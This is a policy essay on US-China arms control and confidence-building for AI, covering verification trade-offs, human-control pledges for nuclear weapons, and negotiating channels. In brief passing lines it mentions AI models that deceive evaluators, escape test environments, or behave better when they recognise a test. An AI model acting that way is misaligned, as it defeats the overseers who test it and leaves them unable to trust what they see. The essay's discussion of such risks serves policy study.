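Two states in an arms race could often reach the same balance of power at less cost by agreeing on limits, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states refuse to let inspectors go everywhere because inspectors would also see things unrelated to the agreement. For example, someone who searches a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other would cheat in secret, but the paper finds this incomplete because a state could prove its honesty by giving inspectors full access.

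Monitoring under an agreement must meet two requirements. It must catch cheating often enough that neither side gains by cheating (the transparency requirement), and it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack or out-arm its rival than to keep the agreement (the security requirement). If any monitoring close enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

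In a simplified version of their model, secret cheating does not pay if

(*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*.

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort produces a weapon before the next check, and *τ* is the chance that monitoring catches an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the reward the cheat loses when the other state finds out, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *k* is the cost of the effort. With invented values of 10 for *S*, 40 for *G* and 2 for *k*, monitoring has to catch at least half of the efforts that have not yet succeeded if *λ* is 20%, and at least 73% of them if *λ* is 25%.

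A military can change software much faster than it can build a warship, so *λ* is high for AI and monitoring has to be close. The model also assumes that the other side learns of a finished weapon at once, but a hidden software setting might go unnoticed at first, which makes AI limits harder to enforce than the formula suggests.

Iraq shows how a rival can misread a refusal to be inspected. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To be thorough, the inspectors had to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that guarded him, while the United States was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Similarly, if Beijing will not show Americans how its nuclear command works, it may be hiding automation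 or only protecting the system from attack.

Better inspection methods can ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The 1987 treaty used narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

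Other scholars attribute the rarity of arms control mainly to domestic politics. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's politics, for instance after a change of leader, can make agreements possible. In her account, when this uncertainty arises, states that used to rely on informal understandings choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception choose intensive verification. Washington and Beijing have informal understandings about AI and also expect deception, so it is hard to say which they would choose.

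Confidence-building measures are easier to agree on than arms limits because neither side has to check the other for cheating. They only have to reveal enough to prevent a misreading. The pledges on human control do set limits, so they face both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements. Monitoring must reveal enough to detect cheating, but not so much that it threatens the security of the country being monitored.

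### Why missiles are easier to count than software is to check

Satellites can spot a missile silo because it is large, stays in one place and takes months to build. Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded in 1972 mainly because satellites had improved in between. In the 1920s the naval powers limited their battleships without inspections, since nobody could hide a battleship during the years it took to build. The naval powers reached no such agreement on aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers.

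AI resembles the aircraft of the 1920s more than the battleships because it has both civilian and military uses. The same model can plan deliveries for a supermarket or an army. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates, in which states may want to restrain military competition over a technology, but not at the expense of its civilian uses. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether a bank or an army is using its computers.

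Software also lacks most of the features that make weapons countable. A drone looks the same whether a distant pilot or a program is steering it. Engineers can copy a program without leaving a visible trace, and an overnight update can remove the step where a human approves an attack. An inspection of software may therefore be worthless a day later, when a count of missile silos would probably still be accurate.

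Access to the program itself would be of limited help. A modern AI model consists largely of billions of numbers set during training, and engineers cannot reliably predict from them what the model will do in a new situation. They have to test it, and they can only test situations that somebody has thought of.

### What experts proposed in 2021 and 2023

*AI and International Stability* (2021), which Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS, lists measures governments could consider. One is an agreement, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, that would set rules for how autonomous, uncrewed aircraft and ships behave near a rival's forces. The two militaries could also announce deployments in disputed areas and use a direct line to ask about odd behaviour.

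One possible rule is that an autonomous vehicle never fires first but fires back if attacked. If both sides programmed their vehicles this way, two of them could meet without starting a fight. Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that a state would harm itself by breaking. An army that refuses to take prisoners, for example, soon faces enemies who fight to the death.

Such an agreement would largely avoid the transparency trade-off because, as CNAS points out, a rival can see what a vehicle does even though it cannot see the code. The US Navy could check a Chinese drone's conduct with its own radar and cameras, without China having to reveal anything extra. But the evidence would cover only peacetime conduct, because either side could load different software when a war began.

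The rules would also have to define what counts as an attack. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship took an American underwater drone from the sea near the Philippines and returned it five days later. Nobody fired, but an armed drone would need instructions for what to do if it were seized. Rules can also fail when they put a weapon at a disadvantage. Before the First World War, the law required warships to follow set procedures before attacking merchant ships. Submarines had to surface to comply, which exposed them to attack, so governments abandoned the rules.

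Horowitz and Scharre also suggested marking vehicles with lights, paint or radio signals to show how autonomous they are, and keeping them out of some areas. Marks would be cheap but easy to fake, and many vehicles switch between modes. Off-limits areas are easy to monitor, but the two governments often disagree about who has the right to be in the places where an encounter would be most dangerous.

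CNAS considered two limits on nuclear weapons. One would require humans to control every decision to launch, and the other would bar states from putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers, submarines or other vehicles meant to return to base.

The principle of human control has since gained the most support. The United States, Britain and France adopted it in 2022, and Biden and Xi affirmed it in Lima in 2024. Sixty countries have endorsed a broader American-led declaration on responsible military AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but China has not. The agreement on autonomous vehicles is still a proposal. Horowitz repeats it in the same 2026 article and suggests building on existing US-China talks on safety at sea.

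The idea has had some support in China. In a February 2020 article, Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, called for US-China confidence-building measures that would cover military AI, and cited the 1972 naval agreement as an example. The article was one officer's view and does not commit the PLA.

In 2023, OpenAI and a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the measures participants proposed: crisis hotlines, incident sharing, system cards (documents in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks), marks that identify AI-generated content, joint exercises, and the sharing of data and tests. Companies could carry out many of these without waiting for governments.

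Some of these ideas have become normal practice or official policy. The incident channel agreed on in September 2026 shares an idea with the proposed hotlines. Large American developers publish system cards, and China requires labels on AI-generated content. An international network of government AI safety institutes began work in November 2024, but without China.

The workshop's participants thought developers could share safety research without sharing research that makes models more capable. Shoker and colleagues give the example of a model that can answer questions about nuclear physics but refuses to explain how to build a bomb. A company can publish how it trained the model to refuse without revealing how to make a model better at physics.

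The distinction is less clear for weapons. CNAS warns that if China learned better ways to test its military AI, it might field systems that were safer but also more effective. A targeting program that rarely mistakes a bus for a tank causes fewer accidents and helps win more battles. Whether the United States should want China to have such a program depends on whether it fears accidental war more than deliberate war. In peacetime, there is a good case for fearing accidental war more, at least for warning systems and nuclear forces.

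### Disclosures from cheapest to most intrusive

*Published policy* shows a rival which limits a government accepts in principle and how it defines its terms. It carries little risk beyond embarrassment if the government then behaves differently. Both governments publish such policies. The Pentagon adopted principles for military AI in 2020, and a 2023 directive required autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2021 China called for human control of such weapons in a position paper for the United Nations.

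The definitions matter more than the principles. In 2022 China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as weapons that act without any human control throughout a task and cannot be stopped once started. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a military could accept the ban and still automate a great deal. An American who saw the word "control" in Chinese statements but not this definition would expect a much stricter limit.

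A country that gives *notice of exercises* tells a rival when and where to expect a swarm of drones, so the rival's radar operators are less likely to mistake the swarm for an attack. The rival also learns where to send its intelligence ships. The voluntary 2014 US-China memorandum on major military activities does not single out autonomous systems. The two sides could state in their notices whether the vehicles are armed and whether people can recall them, which would reveal little beyond what the rival would see during the exercise.

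*Testing methods* show how a government decides that a system is safe enough to use, without revealing how any particular system performed. CNAS suggests that militaries could describe their testing procedures in general terms and keep the technical details secret. The United States encourages other countries to review whether new weapons are lawful, but does not share its own reviews.

Civilian AI is an easier place to start. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that technical experts exchange testing protocols and methods of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The talks would cover a short list of dangers, such as hacking, help with biological weapons and errors that damage critical infrastructure. Each government would share what it had learned without demanding anything in return. Bessent expected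 the AI Dialogue to cover such methods.

China's own guidance suggests the two sides would have plenty to discuss. In its latest safety framework, a Chinese standards committee warns of models that deceive their evaluators, escape from test environments or improve themselves, according to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. American developers worry about the same things. The committee also asks companies to check safety during training, though the framework is not binding.

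The best methods to share would improve safety without improving a weapon. Horowitz compares them to permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authority, but admits in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the technical equivalent for AI is still unclear. Planting false alarms in drills to see whether officers notice them might be an equivalent, because it tests people without revealing anything about a radar.

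A rival learns more from *evaluation results*, including where a system fails. If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the rival can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, so 300 clean trials suggest a rate below 1%. This holds only if the trials resemble real use and the government reports all of them, rather than running 3,000 and publishing the best 300.

A list of a weapon's failures is also a guide to defeating it. The Pentagon's testing office publishes yearly summaries on major weapons but keeps the details secret, and China publishes little of this kind. For civilian models, companies do most of the publishing. China's models are almost all open source, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, so American laboratories can test them without asking Beijing. But Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to Mythos, and in July the US government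 was still restricting the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Beijing therefore has to rely largely on what American companies choose to publish.

The risk of distillation gives Washington a reason not to correct this imbalance by giving China access. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation, and said the Chinese government probably knew. Beijing called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times. The American company could instead run a limited set of test questions itself, which would be safer than open access and would still give Beijing some information.

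*Joint tabletop exercises* show each side how the other would interpret an event and whom it would call. They can also reveal how slowly a government decides and what would provoke it, which the PLA prefers to keep uncertain. Officials can avoid this by playing a part instead of responding as they really would, but that makes the results less useful. The two governments held an exercise on cybercrime in 2016, but the published results of their 2026 AI talks do not mention one on AI.

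Such exercises are needed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. An accident at a hospital or a collision between two drones would be a better first scenario than a war over Taiwan, because officials could answer honestly without exposing war plans.

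*Inspection* would give a rival the most information, but it would also put the most secrets at risk. A visitor to an AI laboratory might learn how to copy the model, and a visitor to a command centre might learn how to disable it. Neither government lets the other's inspectors into its AI laboratories or nuclear command centres. Access to AI companies is limited even for domestic evaluators. The Indian Express reports that Chinese regulators can examine the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but that independent evaluators have no right to follow a model's development from inside a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving evaluators that kind of access in American laboratories, but US rules do not require it.

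A sealed test could work like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory. The two governments would agree on a set of questions, the host would have its model answer them on a computer with no outside connection, and only the score would leave the room. The host could also give the visitors a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The visitors could then tell at the next inspection whether they were testing the same model.

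If one side let the other test an AI model, the tester would not know whether the military used that model. A capable model might also recognise the test and behave better than usual. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral monitor that sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. It would be hard to find one that both Washington and Beijing trusted with their best AI systems.

### Could anyone check the pledges on human control?

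In the White House's wording, the Lima pledge covers "the decision to use nuclear weapons" (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*). An old Soviet system called Perimeter shows how hard it is to say what would break the pledge. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to launch. Suppose China built something similar. It could say that humans kept control, because leaders had switched the system on and officers would fire the missiles. Washington could reply that a machine had made the decision by concluding that the leaders were dead, and the Lima statement does not settle who would be right.

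It would also be hard to detect such a system. Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that specialists still disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. They have had decades to study it and have interviewed Soviet insiders. An American analyst looking for a software setting in today's Chinese command system would have much less to go on.

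The nuclear pledge can be useful even if nobody can check it. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each government wanted human control for its own reasons, regardless of what the other did. If one cheats, the balance of power therefore changes little, but the other is still exposed to accidents. If China automated its launch decisions and the system launched by mistake, American cities would suffer however carefully Washington had controlled its own weapons.

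A rival can also ask whether a government would want to cheat. Horowitz argues that a state is less likely to take risks with AI when it is confident that its nuclear forces could survive a first strike. China has been building more missiles and silos, which alarms Washington but should reduce Beijing's need for automatic retaliation. If Chinese leaders believed that American sensors could find their submarines and mobile missiles, they would be more tempted to automate retaliation. Horowitz adds that autocrats may like automation because it reduces their dependence on soldiers who might disobey. But China's leaders might equally distrust a machine that could act without them.

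Cheating would be more tempting under the broader Shenzhen understanding on military operations, because a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. An outsider might see some of the results, such as a hundred drones changing course together within a fraction of a second. Software must have chosen that manoeuvre, but a general could still have ordered the operation, which is all that the weakest version of Bessent's description requires. A slow response would not prove that a person had thought about it either.

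No single disclosure could prove human control, but several kinds of evidence could make it more likely.

| Evidence | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Which decisions a government reserves for humans | Secret orders may differ |
| Training | Whether officers learn to reject a machine's advice | The host may show only its best crews |
| Procedures | How many people must approve, and how long they have | Wartime rules may be shorter |
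| System design | Whether launch needs a physical step that software cannot perform | Engineers may add a bypass later |

Doctrine is the easiest of these to publish, and the United States has gone further than the Lima statement. In its 2022 nuclear policy, it promised to keep a human involved in actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning systems, which the Lima statement leaves out. Washington would learn more from a matching Chinese sentence than from another general promise of human control.

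Training matters because a human can be present and still contribute nothing. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an experiment in which people monitored a system with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it didn't flag and following its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. A government could report how often its officers rejected planted false alarms without revealing what its sensors can detect, though publishing a low figure would be embarrassing.

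Procedures and system design are more sensitive. An enemy who knows that two particular officers must approve a launch may try to kill them or cut their communications. But a government could reveal that at least two people must approve a launch without saying who or where they are. It could also demonstrate a manual lock on a training device not connected to real weapons.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington is 80% sure that China keeps to the nuclear pledge. An honest China would publish a suitable doctrine 95% of the time and a dishonest one 90%, so publication would raise Washington's confidence only to 81%. If an honest China would also invite observers to a false-alarm drill 60% of the time and a dishonest one 30%, an invitation would then raise it to 89%. The true gain would be smaller, because this calculation treats the doctrine and the drill as independent evidence,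 and a government determined to deceive could stage both.

Governments can also choose promises that are easier to check. If they agreed not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers and submarines, each side could look for visible signs that the other was complying, because a crewed vehicle needs space for people and its crew has to board it. Such a rule would not cover missiles in silos or the software that advises a president. As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, no nuclear state had deployed such an uncrewed vehicle, and American generals had said they wanted people on board. CNAS notes that some states may want these vehicles because they could stay hidden or airborne for long periods and survive a first strike. Agreeing on the rule would be easier before a military has built them and come to depend on them.

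## Who should do the talking?

Mid-level diplomats and White House officials ran the first US-China talks on AI in 2024. In 2026 the two countries' chief trade negotiators took over. They can put a proposal before their presidents within days, but neither commands soldiers or regulates AI models. Past negotiations suggest that a senior envoy works best with technical staff who stay on after the envoy leaves. Private experts can help prepare for official talks, though they tend to claim more credit than they can prove they deserve.

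### From diplomats to trade negotiators

Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American delegation to Geneva in May 2024. Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. Singer (2026) says in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the United States brought technical experts, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted to end export controls. Rush Doshi, who worked on the talks under Biden, complains in The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* that Beijing sent its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency.

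Both descriptions leave out part of the Chinese delegation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the country's AI services, and the ministries for science and industry among the participants. Beijing sent technical agencies but put a diplomat in charge.

Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, points out that Yang's department handles relations with North America, while the ministry's arms control department negotiates on global AI governance. It concludes that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with Washington. An arms control official would probably have had the same instructions about chips, so a different leader might not have changed the outcome. But the Americans could have seen from the list of names that the Chinese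 were coming to discuss something else. Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the talks "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda.

In 2026 the United States chose its lead first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was preparing the talks in May while Washington waited for Beijing to name a counterpart, according to Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit*. The Chinese official involved at that stage was Liao Min, a vice finance minister. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Beijing wanted technical rather than political talks and would take a month to decide which ministries to send. Despite that reported preference, Beijing then sent Vice-Premier He Lifeng, its lead on trade with the United States,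 to meet Bessent in New York.

| | Geneva, 2024 | Bessent and He, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Mid-level officials | Cabinet secretary and vice-premier |
| Technical knowledge | Technology officials on both sides | Finance and trade; they need AI specialists behind them |
| Access to the military | No defence body on either side | No authority over either military |
| Control over companies | US export controls; Chinese AI regulation | US sanctions and investment rules; Chinese economic policy |

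Bessent's standing with Trump is an advantage. *Bessent eyed for Trump's 'AI czar'* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported in September, citing three sources, that he was a frontrunner for a new White House post overseeing AI. But senior officials have little time. Bessent, Vice Premier He and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke by video on 6 November, with an AI exchange due that month. Xinhua's summary, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), covers trade and Chinese complaints about new American restrictions but does not mention AI.

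The lack of military officials matters more now that the talks cover military AI. Bessent announced the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement, although the Treasury has no say over how the Pentagon uses its weapons. AiF identified nine officials at the Shenzhen talks from a broadcast, and none came from a defence or science ministry, though the list may be incomplete. The diplomats had better access to defence officials. China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, met the Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, in Washington in July, according to ICAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

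The companies that build the models have no public role in the talks either. Singer thinks the US government should work closely with them because they know their systems best and can help officials avoid giving away secrets. He adds that officials must keep the companies' own interests in mind. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended the Beijing and Washington summits, according to The Straits Times. But Nvidia makes chips and wants to sell them to China, and it would know little about why another company's AI agent had entered a hospital network.

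### An envoy with the leader's ear

Between May 2023 and August 2024, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi in Vienna, Malta, Bangkok and Beijing, usually for two days at a time. Sullivan saw Biden daily, and Wang sat on the party's Politburo and ran its foreign affairs office. They first met three months after the balloon incident froze most high-level contact. In Bangkok, they agreed to hold the AI talks that spring. In Beijing, Sullivan also met General Zhang Youxia, the most senior officer under Xi, and the two governments planned a call between theatre commanders, which took place within two weeks.

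The channel between Sullivan and Wang had limits. A few weeks after the Vienna meeting, China still refused a formal meeting between the two defence ministers. Sullivan and Wang arranged the Geneva talks, but the talks went badly because an envoy's access to the president could not make up for the lack of an agreed agenda. The channel also depended on Sullivan, who left office in January 2025. In May 2026, the NCAFP, an American foreign policy group, urged the two governments to set up a similar channel (NCAFP, 2026).

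Bessent and He now do part of that job, but Beijing cannot be sure how far Bessent speaks for the rest of the cabinet. KJZZ reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours selling American chips to China, that Bessent is more hawkish, and that Trump has acknowledged both views. Trump may therefore abandon a promise Bessent makes about technology if Lutnick persuades him to.

### Staff who stay

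Paul Triolo told Quartz in July that the first meeting would probably try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model. Even that can take years. Brookings and Tsinghua University started a private dialogue on AI and national security in 2019 and published a glossary in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that the point was also to understand why the two sides define terms differently.

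In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who takes part in similar talks, says the two groups talked past each other about autonomous weapons until both wrote their definitions down. Even a word like "system" could come back from translation as "platform". Ministers who meet for a day every few months cannot do this work, but permanent technical staff could, as the advisers to the US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission did between its sessions.

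Permanent staff also protect a channel when its leading officials leave or are removed. Charles Brown and Liu Zhenli spoke in December 2023 as the top American and Chinese officers. Trump dismissed Brown in February 2025, and in January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Liu and Zhang Youxia, whom Sullivan had met. Chhabra left government and joined Anthropic. He Lifeng will be 72 when the Communist Party chooses its next leadership in autumn 2027, and may well retire. Deputies, written procedures and joint handover meetings would let new officials start from what their predecessors agreed.

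A change of party in Washington might not end the talks. In Semafor's *Debatable*, the Republican senator James Lankford supports them and the Democrat Andy Kim is open to them, while another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, warns that they could lead to intellectual property theft. China also builds ties with Americans outside the administration. On 12 November 2026, the Communist Party's international department held a dialogue in Beijing with representatives of American political parties and business, according to UA.News' *China and US hold political dialogue ahead of APEC summit* (2026).

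### What a back channel costs

A back channel lets two leaders' trusted aides negotiate in private, often without telling their own officials. In early 1971 the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which led to the 1972 limits on nuclear forces, had stalled. Moscow wanted to limit only missile defences, while Washington wanted to limit offensive missiles as well. William Hyland, an aide to President Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, recalls in the State Department's *A Key Point in Our Relationship* that Kissinger planned to break the deadlock through the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. On 9 January Kissinger offered Dobrynin a treaty on missile defences tied to a freeze on offensive missiles. *Nixon and Arms Control*, an introduction to White House recordings, says that Kissinger and Nixon did not tell senior security officials about these private talks.

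Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, was one of the officials who did not know about Kissinger's channel with Dobrynin. That May his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, began to raise Kissinger's proposal with him in Vienna. "Our channel is not working properly," Kissinger told Dobrynin by telephone on 11 May, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Smith could easily have rejected his own president's offer without knowing it. After he learned of the channel, he told the secretary of state that NATO allies would dislike the procedure, as he records in *Memorandum of Conversation*.

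The back channel broke the deadlock. On 20 May 1971 the two governments announced that they would work on both kinds of limit, and a year later they signed agreements on both. But Kissinger had left it unclear whether the freeze covered missiles on submarines, and the official negotiators had to sort this out under pressure. In *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Kissinger (1972) was still telling Smith on 21 May, five days before the signing, to credit the Soviet side with about 41 to 43 modern submarines instead of 48. In a reply that month about older diesel submarines, Smith said his wording was the best he could suggest "in view of short time in which you wanted answer".

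Few people were in a position to catch a mistake. Kissinger later wrote in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that Nixon was not interested in the technical details of the talks. State Department historians say the messages between Kissinger and Smith often showed "miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding".

A back channel can establish whether two leaders want a deal, but at least one specialist should see any text before an envoy offers it. Bessent gave three versions of the Shenzhen understanding, whereas a specialist drafting a sentence for both governments would have had to choose one.

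### How unofficial talks work

In Track 2 talks, private experts can try out ideas that neither government has to defend. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, says that this gives governments "total deniability" and that serving officials lack time for a hundred hours of discussion. Many participants are former officials who can brief their old colleagues. The American group that met Chinese experts in Thailand in May 2024 saw Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to see them again afterwards, according to DefenseScoop.

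Serving officials take part in Track 1.5 talks, so their governments hear the discussion first-hand, but people may speak less freely with officials present. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one such meeting in Beijing in August 2026, with Chinese agencies, think tanks and the Asia Society, an American organisation. The difference between Track 1.5 and unofficial Track 2 talks is smaller on the Chinese side, because the state runs most universities and think tanks.

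The Thailand group had earlier tried an exercise with two imaginary countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, in which a software fault caused one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. The participants realised that nobody would believe software was to blame unless the country responsible had already shown how carefully it tested its weapons. An American participant says the exercise convinced the Chinese experts that general principles were not enough, and the group went on to draft standards for testing and for investigating accidents. Agreeing on the details was harder, and one Chinese participant proposed a 75% safety level, though he may have been joking.

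### Did physicists bring about the ABM Treaty?

The usual example of successful Track 2 talks is Pugwash, a series of conferences that has brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. In 1964 American scientists told senior Soviet ones that missile defences would fail against a determined attacker and lead both sides to build more missiles. They proposed a treaty to limit such defences (von Hippel 1989, *Arms control physics*). The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected this argument when the US defence secretary made it at a summit in June 1967, but his government signed the ABM Treaty in 1972.

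Soviet scientists gave the Americans much of the credit. Physics Today's *Gorbachev’s unofficial arms control advisers* describes a 1983 letter in which a group of them recalled that American physicists had helped convince senior Soviet colleagues in the late 1960s. In 1972 Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant in Pugwash, credited its proposals with six treaties, including the ban on most nuclear tests. He had reason to overstate its influence, since he was writing about his own group's work for the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

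Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* that such networks mattered, while other observers consider their influence negligible. The timing supports him on one point, since the scientists were making the case to Soviet colleagues three years before the American government put it to Kosygin. But Moscow had other reasons to sign. The United States was building its own missile defence, which the Soviet Union wanted to limit whatever it thought of the physics. A reader commenting on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* also warns that if people study Pugwash because it succeeded, it shows what unofficial talks can do but not how often they do it.

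### Today's expert talks

Two private foundations fund the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, which meets in neutral countries, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together prominent computer scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of China. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

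Other groups discuss related subjects. A dialogue by Beijing's Grandview Institute and the British mediators Inter Mediate covered AI's effects on nuclear security, according to CUSEF, a Hong Kong foundation. NTI, an American group that works on nuclear risks, held talks near Beijing in July because official contact on nuclear security had broken down (NTI, 2026). These dialogues can outlast several governments. One on economics has run since 2010. It held its 30th round in April 2026, according to SAIF's *2026 U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue Convened in Shanghai* (2026).

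It is much harder to show what any of this has added to government texts. Brookings has the best case, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Its experts and Tsinghua's had agreed that humans should control launch decisions, and at an event reported in Brookings (2025) the hosts were "proud to say" that Biden and Xi had endorsed the principle. Before the Geneva talks, a Brookings roadmap summarised by Longterm Wiki had recommended starting with this subject. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had never made such a statement.

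The American government had adopted the principle in 2022 and was already pressing China to do the same, so it did not need Brookings for the idea. The dialogue may have helped more in Beijing, where Chinese experts could tell officials that the pledge was safe to accept, but no published Chinese document confirms this.

| Government text | Unofficial forerunner | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|
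| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Scientists' treaty proposal, 1964 | Dates, and Soviet scientists' recollections |
| Woodside agreement to hold AI talks, 2023 | Track 2 talks on military AI | An unnamed participant's opinion in DefenseScoop |
| Lima statement, 2024 | Brookings-Tsinghua agreement on human control | Similar content, dates and participants' claims |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Experts' calls for an AI incident line | Similar content, but officials had the same idea |

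The last row includes Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who on 12 May 2026 called for a way to communicate about AI incidents, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Two days earlier, American officials had told reporters they wanted such a channel. The glossary is a more concrete product, but the governments show no sign of using it, and their September 2026 texts use different names for AI itself.

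### Visas, lawyers and spies

A 2020 US proclamation bars entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. Meeting at neutral venues avoids some of these obstacles. But Americans with security clearances must report many of their foreign contacts, and Chinese academics usually need permission to travel. These checks favour retired officials and trusted regular participants over the young engineers who know the newest systems.

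Scientists may also fear prosecution. In 2021, American prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, over his ties to China, then dropped the case a year later. China widened its anti-espionage law in 2023 to cover more kinds of documents and data. US export rules can treat telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as an export. They exempt published information, but a remark at a closed meeting may not be exempt, so an engineer may need to be more careful in a private dialogue than in a public paper.

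Some suspicion of Track 2 talks has a basis. At one such meeting in Singapore in spring 2026, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for its Mythos model, and Anthropic refused. The request alarmed the White House, and American officials said Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, in a comment translated by AI Safety in China, worries instead that governments will use AI security as an excuse to restrict ordinary scientific exchange.

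An American in the Thailand talks assumes that someone at every meeting is collecting information on the visitors, and does not mind, because their arguments reach the Chinese government faster through intelligence reports. This works only if the visitors know what they must not say. Singer suggests excluding specialist biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous, and the methods testers use to try to make a model reveal sensitive data. If both delegations put such a list in writing beforehand, an engineer could cite it to refuse a request like the one in Singapore, and to show investigators at home what the meeting was meant to cover.

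## How should expectations be set, and should chip controls be part of the talks?

The United States and China do best when they make modest commitments, write them down in identical wording and warn each other before taking a hostile step. Past talks also support keeping chip controls out of the AI Dialogue, because China has agreed to modest AI measures several times while the United States was tightening those controls. Nobody has yet tested whether China would agree to anything more ambitious under those conditions.

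### Why surprise makes a hostile step worse

A government judges a rival's act partly by what it had expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington is negotiating in bad faith, and that a government in bad faith would issue a new chip rule 90% of the time. If Washington has always said it will keep tightening controls, Beijing might expect even a sincere partner to issue the rule 80% of the time, so the rule raises its suspicion only to 33%. If a warm summit has led Beijing to think the controls are frozen, it might expect a sincere partner to issue the rule only 20% of the time, and the same rule raises its suspicion to 66%.

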